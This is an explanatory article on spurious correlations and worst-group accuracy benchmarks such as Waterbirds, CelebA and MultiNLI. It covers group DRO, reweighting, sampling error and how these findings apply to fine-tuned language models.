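# Worst-Group Benchmarks for Spurious Correlation, and Whether Their Findings Hold for Fine-Tuned Language Models

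## Spurious correlations, groups and fine-tuning

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A model that learns the pattern can do well on data similar to its training data but fail where the pattern breaks. Researchers measure this failure with benchmarks that sort test examples into groups and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The best known is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually indicate the kind of bird. The early findings from these benchmarks came from image classifiers and from text classifiers that are small by today's standards. Developers now build many text systems by fine-tuning a large language model, which means taking a model that has already learned from an enormous body of text and training it a little further. Anyone who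 wants to apply the older findings to these fine-tuned models needs to know whether they still hold.

### A worked example

Suppose someone wants a program that decides whether a film review is favourable. They collect 1,000 reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable. The verdict is the *label*, which is what the program has to predict. Most of the favourable reviews happen to be about romances, and most of the unfavourable ones happen to be about horror films. Genre is then a *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, since a critic can love a horror film.

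A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two verdicts and two genres make four groups. Favourable horror reviews and unfavourable romance reviews are *minority groups* because they break the usual pairing and are rare in the training data.

| Group | Training reviews | Accuracy of a pure genre rule | Accuracy of a mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
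| Favourable, romance | 450 | 100% | 98% |
| Unfavourable, horror | 450 | 100% | 98% |
| Unfavourable, romance | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Favourable, horror | 50 | 0% | 40% |
| Average, groups as common as in training | | 90% | 92.7% |
| Average, groups equally common | | 50% | 71.5% |

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that predicts the label from the spurious attribute instead of performing the task. Here the crudest shortcut is to call every romance review favourable and every horror review unfavourable, which is right for 900 of the 1,000 reviews. Trained classifiers are seldom that crude. The last column shows a hypothetical classifier that uses some of the opinion words and falls back on genre when they are hard to interpret. It scores 92.7% on fresh reviews from the same source but misclassifies six in ten of the enthusiastic horror reviews. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group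 it handles worst, is therefore 40%.

A *group shift* is a change between training and test in how common each group is, while the kind of reviews within each group stays the same. If all four groups become equally common, the mixed classifier's accuracy drops to 71.5%. On a site that publishes only horror reviews, half of them favourable, its accuracy would be 69%. Overall accuracy is a weighted mean of the four group accuracies, so no group shift can push it below 40%, the accuracy on the worst group. The main appeal of worst-group accuracy is that it gives a lower bound for every possible mix of these groups.

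A pattern close to the invented one appears in real reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained classifiers on 1,707 IMDb film reviews and found that simple linear models associated "romantic" with favourable reviews and "horror" with unfavourable ones. They also paid crowd workers to rewrite reviews to reverse their verdicts without making unnecessary changes, and the workers left the genre words alone. A support vector machine using word frequencies classified 80.0% of the original reviews correctly and 51.0% of the rewritten ones, which is about chance. BERT, an early language model, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Rewriting a review breaks every accidental pattern in it at once, so these drops measure more than the effect of genre.

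Kaushik and colleagues also point out that ordinary statistics can't distinguish a spurious predictor from a proper one, because "romantic" and "wonderful" may predict the label equally well. They draw the distinction causally, calling a feature spurious if changing it would leave the correct label unchanged. Benchmark builders therefore have to use their judgement about the task to decide which features are spurious, since they can't tell from the training data alone.

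### Why a good average can hide the failure

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), and it picks the model parameters that make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar\ell_g(\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, $n$ is the number of examples, $n_g$ is the number in group $g$, and $\bar\ell_g$ is the average loss within that group. The second form is the first with the examples sorted into groups. Each minority group in the film example has a weight of only 0.05, so a classifier can do badly on it without raising the overall loss much.

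Small weights are only part of the explanation. According to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), ERM also favours the spurious attribute when it is easier to learn than the task. Genre, for example, is plausibly easier to learn than irony or faint praise. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes what follows during training. The model learns the spurious feature first, and because that feature already sorts most examples correctly, the model never properly learns the features that define the class. On one of the paper's image datasets, ERM reached 96.0% on average and 29.3% on the worst group.

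An ordinary test set will not expose this, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same accidental correlations. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, remark that models that do well on such tests have to some extent solved the dataset rather than the task. Training accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction in this dataset. Even in its worst group, the model classified 99.9% of the training pairs correctly. On test pairs, its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7%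 in the worst group. They propose *group DRO*, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

### What a group shift is not

*Class imbalance* is a simpler problem. If 900 of the reviews were favourable and 100 unfavourable, with both genres equally common under each verdict, a classifier would tend to predict "favourable" whatever the genre. Rebalancing the labels would address that. In the film example, the classifier fails even though the labels are already balanced, 500 to 500.

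An attribute can also be rare without predicting the label. If a dataset has 900 romance reviews and 100 horror reviews, each half positive and half negative, genre carries no information about sentiment, but the classifier may still be weak on horror because it saw few examples. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this attribute imbalance and distinguish it from spurious correlation. They list Waterbirds under spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, but MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, although Sagawa and colleagues had used it as a case of spurious correlation. The classification matters because Yang and colleagues found that existing training methods help with some of these shifts and not with others.

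Group shift differs from a shift to a new domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses "subpopulation shift" for cases where every kind of test data already occurs in training and only the proportions change. Group shift is one instance. In domain generalization, by contrast, the test data come from sources absent from training, such as tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training images. A film-review classifier applied to restaurant reviews faces a new domain. Its worst-group accuracy on film reviews gives no lower bound on its accuracy there, because the bound holds only for mixtures of the groups used to measure it. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction can be unclear, for instance when a test domain appears in training at a very low frequency.

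If all 500 favourable reviews were about romances and all 500 unfavourable ones about horror films, the training set would have no minority groups. Ye and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation excludes this case, because it requires the attribute to occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a correlation can be both perfect and spurious, which seems right. A method that gives extra weight to minority examples would have no examples to reweight in this training set, though a tester could still write some for the test set.

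### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In *pretraining*, most current language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, using a very large corpus. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. To fine-tune a model into a classifier, developers add a small output layer with one score per label and train on labelled examples by ERM. Sagawa and colleagues did this with BERT, which had learned in pretraining to fill in masked words. Everything in the film example applies to such a classifier without changes.

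In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model still generates text, and it is trained to reproduce example answers token by token. When the examples pair plain-language instructions with suitable responses, this is called *instruction tuning*, and the result is an instruction-tuned model like those behind most chat assistants. SFT is also ERM, because it minimizes the average loss over the examples, where the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the given answer. If an irrelevant feature of the prompt correlates with the answers in the dataset, using that feature lowers the loss, just as using genre did for the classifier.

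*Preference training* trains a model on judgements of which answers are better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model, without needing a separate model to score the answers.

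Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs of answers. It makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable, relative to a reference model. Its loss is modelled on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses.

All of these procedures can change every weight in the model or only a small number. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices instead. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian variant, a layer with frozen weight matrix $\theta_0$ turns an input $x$ into

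$$y=\theta_0x+\theta_B\theta_Ax$$

where $\theta_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\theta_B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the *rank*, and it sets the size of the addition. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, and at rank 8 the two added matrices hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% of that. LoRA limits how far fine-tuning can move the model. It leaves the loss itself alone, so the method gives no reason in principle to expect a shortcut to go away.

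### Three questions about language models

Whether the benchmark findings hold for fine-tuned language models is easier to answer as three smaller questions. The first is whether the same failure occurs in these models. The second is whether the worst-group score can still be computed and still means the same thing. The third is whether the remedies work and rank in the same order.

The evidence is mixed on whether the failure carries over to fine-tuned language models. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's accuracy may have dropped only slightly on film reviews because pretraining covers so much text that a chance pattern in one small dataset may not hold in the rest. But BERT did much worse on their sentence pairs. After fine-tuning on about 500,000 pairs from SNLI, a dataset with the same task as MultiNLI, it scored 90.4% on original test pairs and 54.3% on pairs whose first sentence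 the workers had rewritten to change the label. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results, using instruction-tuned models from Meta's Llama family. When they raised the share of training examples with a spurious pattern from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell on some tasks and held steady or rose slightly on others.

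Worst-group accuracy is also hard to apply to models that answer in free text. It requires a fixed set of labels, a known attribute value for every test example, and enough examples in each group to measure. Free-text answers have no fixed set of labels, and the attribute may be in the answer instead of the input. In one of the datasets that Shuieh and colleagues built, the correct answers tend to contain an irrelevant date and the rejected ones do not. Because the model writes its own answer at test time, nobody can sort the test questions beforehand by whether a date is present. Shuieh and colleagues reported plain accuracy on test data broader than the training data, and used a second language model to judge which answers to open-ended questions were correct.

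Even where the groups exist, a low score on one of them can mean something different for a fine-tuned language model. In the film example, the makers of the training set know it has only 50 favourable horror reviews, so a low score on that group suggests that the shortage is the cause. Nobody has counted such reviews in the pretraining corpus of a large language model. If a fine-tuned model scores low on the group, the cause might be the fine-tuning data, an association the model already had, or horror reviews being harder to read.

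Group DRO, one of the remedies, needs *group labels*, annotations of which group each training example belongs to, and fine-tuning sets of instructions and responses rarely include them. The ranking of methods may also depend on the task. When Shuieh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and KTO, none of which is specifically a remedy for shortcuts, the two preference methods (DPO and KTO) did better than SFT on arithmetic but worse on questions about a document.

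The failure, the worst-group score and the remedy may not all carry over to a new setting. A model can take a shortcut in a task whose examples nobody can sort into groups, so the score can't be computed even though the failure is real. A tester can also compute the score for a model that has no such failure. Even when both carry over, a remedy may not, as Sagawa and colleagues found in going from images to text. They got large gains from group DRO only when they also kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly. A heavy penalty on large weights worked for their image models but brought no improvement for BERT on MultiNLI. They had to stop BERT's training early instead, and group DRO then reached 77.7% on the worst group, against 66.0% for ERM.

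## How Waterbirds is built and how its score is computed

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group DRO on images with a spurious correlation they controlled. The task is to classify the bird in each image as a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, either water or land.

### Building the images

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph comes with the species name and a mask showing which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues first reduced the species to two labels. They labeled seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.

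They then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a dataset of photographs sorted by type of location. Water backgrounds came from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and land backgrounds from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". Pasting a bird onto a new background doesn't change whether it is a waterbird, so the background is certainly irrelevant to the label. They also released scripts for building versions with other backgrounds or group sizes.

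In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, and the remaining 5% of each have the other background. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give the resulting training counts:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
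| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,260 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,260 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 640 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 640 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 |

The test total comes from *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The group sizes in the last column are estimates calculated from the standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report.

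Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, so a land background predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background does. About 98% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, but only 85% of those with a water background show a waterbird. Both the background and the rarity of waterbirds make a classifier more likely to mislabel a waterbird on land, which is probably why this group, rather than landbirds on water, tends to have the lowest accuracy. Classifying by background alone would be right for 95% of the training images and wrong for every image in both minority groups.

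Sagawa and colleagues used CUB's official test set and set aside a random 20% of the official training photographs (1,199 images) for validation, that is, for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. In both the validation and test sets, half of each class is on water and half on land. The four groups are not all the same size because the classes are unequal.

The validation and test sets are balanced because a 95/5 split would leave too few waterbirds on land, about 14 in the validation set and 64 in the test set. With only 14 images, each one changes the group's accuracy by about seven points, which makes that accuracy a poor guide for tuning. Sagawa and colleagues could create more mismatched images by pasting birds onto different backgrounds. Someone with a real dataset usually can't, and would probably split a validation set off from the skewed training data. Sagawa and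 colleagues acknowledge this and expect tuning by worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier in that case. Published Waterbirds scores therefore depend on better validation data than most practitioners will have.

### CelebA and MultiNLI

The same paper sets up two more datasets, and here the groups come from data that already existed.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Waterbird or landbird | Blond or dark hair | Entailed, neutral or contradictory |
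| Spurious attribute | Background | Gender | Negation word in the second sentence |
| Number of groups | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Smallest training group | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word |
| Smallest test group | About 640 | 180 | About 900 |
| Mix of groups in the test set | Balanced within each class | Roughly as in training | Roughly as in training |

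CelebA contains celebrity photographs with attributes marked for each face. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, and kept the official split. Jo and colleagues count 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training set. These counts make CelebA a different sort of test from Waterbirds. Labeling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for only 55% of the training images, because most of the women aren't blond either, while labeling everyone not blond would be right for 85%. Gender is useful to a classifier mainly because only 2% of the men are blond, which nearly rules out the blond label for them.

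MultiNLI needed a new split because its official test set is accessible only through an online leaderboard, which doesn't show accuracy per group. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public training and development data, shuffled them and put 50% into training, 20% into validation and 30% into testing. They dropped pairs whose annotators had not agreed on a label. A pair counts as containing negation if its second sentence has any of the words "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". This test is crude, since a pair whose second sentence has "not" but none of those four words counts as having no negation.

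### The score and the average beside it

Let $T_g$ be the set of test examples in group $g$, and $m_g$ their number. The accuracy on the group is the fraction of them that the model $f$ classifies correctly, and worst-group accuracy is the smallest of these fractions:

$$\text{acc}_g=\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i\in T_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{WGA}=\min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise. The tester doesn't fix the worst group in advance. It is whichever group comes out lowest for the model at hand, and two models with the same score may be failing on different groups.

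Papers usually print an average next to the worst-group score. On Waterbirds this is not the plain fraction of correct test images. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy on each test group and then weight the groups by their share of the training set:

$$\text{average}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $n$ is their total. Suppose a classifier gets 99.5% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water, 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its average is

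$$0.730\times 99.5+0.038\times 80+0.220\times 95+0.012\times 60\approx 97.3\%$$

This calculation uses the exact counts rather than the rounded shares. The plain fraction of test images classified correctly would be about 87%, because landbirds on water are 39% of the test set and only 3.8% of the training set. The 97.3% is a sensible measure of how well the model would do on new images from the same source as its training data, while the 87% depends on how the designers happened to balance the test set.

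The example also shows how little the average reflects accuracy on the smallest group. If the classifier misclassified every waterbird on land, its worst-group accuracy would fall from 60% to 0%, but its average accuracy would fall only from 97.3% to 96.6%.

Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, follow the same procedure but justify the weighting by the small number of minority images. That scarcity is the reason for balancing the test set, and the weighting undoes the balancing's effect on the average. They note that CelebA and MultiNLI need no such correction because their test sets keep the training proportions. Vilouras and colleagues label the weighted figure "adjusted" average accuracy, which is useful because readers can't otherwise tell which average a paper has used.

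### Sampling error

A worst-group score rests on the images of one group, however large the whole test set is. If the true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $m$ independent examples of it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With 640 waterbirds on land, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points. Standard errors are larger on CelebA because only 180 of its 19,962 test images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of 3.7 points for a model with 47.8% accuracy on this group and 2.3 points for one with 88.9%.

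Many later papers give a different error figure, the spread over repeated training runs. Jo and colleagues, for instance, list group DRO at 90.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds and their own method at 90.8%, each with a spread of 0.2 points. On 640 images, 0.2 points is about one bird. The spread measures how much the result depends on randomness in training. The error from which birds happen to be in the test set is several times larger, and the spread leaves it out. Two models tested on the same images share some of that error, since both tend to fail on the same hard pictures, so it is better to compare them by counting the images that only one of them gets right.

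Taking the minimum adds a bias. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 640 test images. Each measured accuracy will miss 90% by a little, some above and some below, and the score is the one that came out lowest. On average, the lowest of four such measurements is about one standard error below the truth, so the expected score is 88.8%. With sixteen groups of the same size it would be about 87.9%. In general

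$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \widehat{\text{acc}}_g\big]\le \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

where the hat marks a measured accuracy. The bias almost disappears when one group is far below the others, as in the invented example, because chance then can't change which group is lowest. It is largest for models that do about equally well on every group, which is what a remedy such as group DRO is supposed to produce. The score therefore slightly understates the benefit of a successful remedy. Smaller groups make this worse, and a tester who divides the data more finely in order to find hidden failures should expect a lower score from that alone.

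Noise also affects the choice of model. Kim and colleagues and Jo and colleagues both follow Sagawa and colleagues in picking the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. If waterbirds are as common in the Waterbirds validation set as in training, it has roughly 140 waterbirds on land, and the standard error at 90% accuracy is 2.5 points. Choosing between two settings whose true accuracies differ by a point is then not much better than guessing. The chosen version's validation score will also tend to be too high, because it was chosen partly by chance, so the score to report is the one on the test set.

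### Other scores

Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, criticise worst-group accuracy because it depends on only one group's accuracy. The simplest of the several alternatives they list is the equal-weight mean of the group accuracies, which is the accuracy on a test set where all groups are equally common. This mean is less noisy than the minimum and has no downward bias, but high accuracy on three groups can hide low accuracy on the fourth.

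Another option is to sort classes into bands by how many training examples they have and report an average for each band. Wei and colleagues give the example of a "head" of classes with more than 100 examples, a "torso" with 20 to 100 and a "tail" with fewer. They regard the choice of bands as somewhat arbitrary, and applying these bands to the groups here supports that view. On Waterbirds, the torso would contain only the 56 waterbirds on land, and the head would contain everything else. On CelebA, all four groups would be in the head, so there would be only one average to report.

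Their own proposal is a partial worst case, which they call $\delta$-worst accuracy. The tester picks a reference mix of groups $r$ and asks how low the accuracy can go if the real mix $q$ stays within a distance $\delta$ of it:

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,\text{acc}_g\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q,r)\le\delta$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $D$ measures how different two mixes are. If $r$ weights all groups equally, then $\delta=0$ gives the equal-weight mean, and a large enough $\delta$ gives worst-group accuracy.

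One convenient choice of $D$ is the total variation distance, the share of the weight that has to move to turn one mix into the other. For the invented classifier, with equal weights as the reference mix and $\delta = 0.1$, the worst case moves a tenth of the weight from the group at 99.5% to the group at 60%, which lowers the accuracy from 83.6% to 79.7%. With the training mix as the reference, the same move lowers it from 97.3% to 93.3%. Because the result depends heavily on the reference mix, the score is most useful to someone who knows roughly what mix to expect and wants protection against being somewhat wrong. Without that knowledge, the plain minimum is easier to defend.

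Some papers also report the gap in accuracy between groups, or between the average and the worst group. A small gap is easy to misread, as three invented classifiers show. The first is the one above. The second scores 92%, 88%, 90% and 86% on the four groups, in the order of the first table. The third scores 75% on all four.

| Score | Relies on background | Nearly even | Uniformly weak |
|---|---|---|---|
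| Average, weighted as in training | 97.3% | 91.3% | 75% |
| Equal-weight mean | 83.6% | 89.0% | 75% |
| Partial worst case (equal weights, $\delta=0.1$) | 79.7% | 88.4% | 75% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 86% | 75% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 39.5 points | 6 points | 0 points |

The uniformly weak classifier has the smallest gap, but almost nobody would want to use it. In real results, too, the gap can shrink mainly because the average falls. Vilouras and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. On Waterbirds, ordinary distillation gave an adjusted average of 95.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%. Their version, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, gave 86.6% and 81.7%. They take the remaining gap of about 5 points as a sign that the small network doesn't rely on the background. But of the 12.3 points by which the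 gap shrank, 8.6 came from the fall in the average and only 3.7 from improvement in the worst group.

It is safest to publish each group's accuracy and number of test examples. There are only four or six groups, and a reader can compute any of these scores from those figures.

### Shifts within a group, and mislabelled birds

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound only if the kinds of examples within each group stay the same. Groups based on hair colour and gender, for example, show little about how a model handles glasses. In one experiment, Jo and colleagues removed blond men with glasses from the CelebA training set and then tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. The 59.8% is noisy because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, but a drop of almost 30 points is too large to be chance.

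They did the same with Waterbirds, so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. Although this should have made the test harder, group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly above its 90.6% on the original dataset. The score was higher because Jo and colleagues had also corrected the labels of three landbird species that the original dataset counts as waterbirds: the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. When they made the same corrections to the original dataset, group DRO scored 94.1% there, so the shifted version was harder once both versions had corrected labels.

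Jo and colleagues describe the error as already known, citing *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022). It may have come from a careless text search for "tern", because terns are on the list of seabirds and the three species' names contain "Western" or "Eastern", which both include those letters.

Three of CUB's 200 species are land birds mislabelled as waterbirds, which is enough to affect the score. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so these three account for nearly 90 of the roughly 1,280 test images labelled as waterbirds, or about 7%. Half of these are on land backgrounds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on the minority group, waterbirds on land, because its correct answers for the mislabelled birds would count as errors. A model trained on the same wrong labels can partly learn them and score higher,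 but this is hardly an improvement. Differences of a point or two between methods above 90% on the original dataset may reflect how they handle pewees and meadowlarks rather than how much they rely on the background. Scores on the original and corrected labels are also not comparable, so anyone who reports a Waterbirds result should say which version they used.

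## Training methods the benchmarks compare

Most methods for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts change how much each training example counts. They differ in how they set the weights and in whether they need group labels for the whole training set, only for a smaller held-out set, or supposedly not at all.

### Upweighting and subsampling

The simplest remedy is to make every group count equally. *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that depends on its group:

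$$\hat\theta_w=\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad w_g=\frac{n}{n_g}$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. Sagawa and colleagues implement this by drawing training images from each group with equal probability. In one epoch, or 4,795 draws, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then comes up about 21 times on average, while a typical landbird on land comes up once every three epochs.

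*Subsampling* discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 9,126 of the 206,175 training sentence pairs in MultiNLI. Training is fast, and the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label in the remaining data, but the method discards more than 95% of each training set.

Both methods need a group label for every training example. Both also fix the weights by group size before training starts, although small groups are not always hard to learn.

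### Group DRO

Group DRO sets the weights by loss instead of size. Its objective, the loss of the worst group, has two equivalent forms:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\max_g\bar\ell_g(\theta)=\arg\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g\,\bar\ell_g(\theta)$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted mean of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The second form leads to a practical algorithm, which shifts the weights gradually while the model trains. Each step goes as follows:

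1. Pick a group $g$ at random, then a training example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the model with a gradient step scaled by the group's weight, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of the two updates. If $\eta_q$ is 0.01 and the loss on one group stays 1 unit above the loss on the others, that group's weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the rest after 100 examples from each group. Its examples then have more effect on the model's parameters, so its loss should fall, and the weight shifts towards whichever group now has the highest loss.

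An earlier version of the algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the support for using it on neural networks is experimental. Researchers have since adapted the method to preference training.

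For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights can match group DRO's solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. The paper gives a counterexample with two training examples and a single parameter. A middle value of the parameter gives a worst loss of 0.6. Towards either end of the range, one example's loss becomes low while the other's rises to 1.0. With any fixed weights, the weighted average loss is lowest at one of the ends, whereas group DRO picks the middle.

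The method also has an optional correction for group size. A low training loss on a small group is less likely to carry over to new examples. In one group DRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. The *group-size adjustment* adds a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}}=\arg\min_\theta\max_g\left\{\bar\ell_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

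The constant $C$ has to be tuned, and the best value on the Waterbirds validation set was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training therefore continues to prioritize the smaller group after the raw losses become equal. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. With $C=4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

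Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the labels don't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person is wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups instead of 4. Group DRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

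### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, in which case group DRO adds little to ERM. If the loss on every training example is close to zero, so is the average loss of every group, and a model that minimizes the overall average loss also minimizes the highest group loss. The model can still fail on new minority examples, because it may have memorized the 56 waterbirds on land without learning what makes them waterbirds.

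*Regularization* means limiting how closely a model fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a penalty on large weights, with a coefficient of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001. The other was early stopping, which cut training from 300 epochs to one on Waterbirds, from 50 to one on CelebA and from 20 to three on MultiNLI. Worst-group test accuracy changed as follows:

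| Regularization | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | No benefit | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularization improved group DRO on all three datasets but made ERM much worse on the two image datasets. When a model can't fit every example, the training objective determines where it makes errors. Under ERM, these errors fall in the smallest groups, where they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so a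 good worst-group result in training carries over better to new images.

The paper states that group DRO brought no improvement under standard regularization. Its results table supports this for CelebA and, within sampling error, for MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, the table shows a rise from 60.0% to 76.9%, which is far too large to be sampling error. This is possibly because the training loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the group weights still influence which of the many models that fit the training data almost perfectly is chosen. Strong regularization clearly helped, but the claim that group DRO does not help without it is too strong.

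The same reasoning applies to upweighting, since multiplying a loss of zero by 86 still gives zero. Sagawa and colleagues cite Byrd and Lipton (2019), *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, which found that weighting had little effect on neural networks unless it was combined with regularization.

### The 2019 results

For their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and stopping points for all three methods and picked the settings with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The ERM scores differ slightly from those above because this search was wider. Average accuracy is in brackets.

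| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 66.4% (82.8%) |
| Upweighting | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 64.8% (81.2%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
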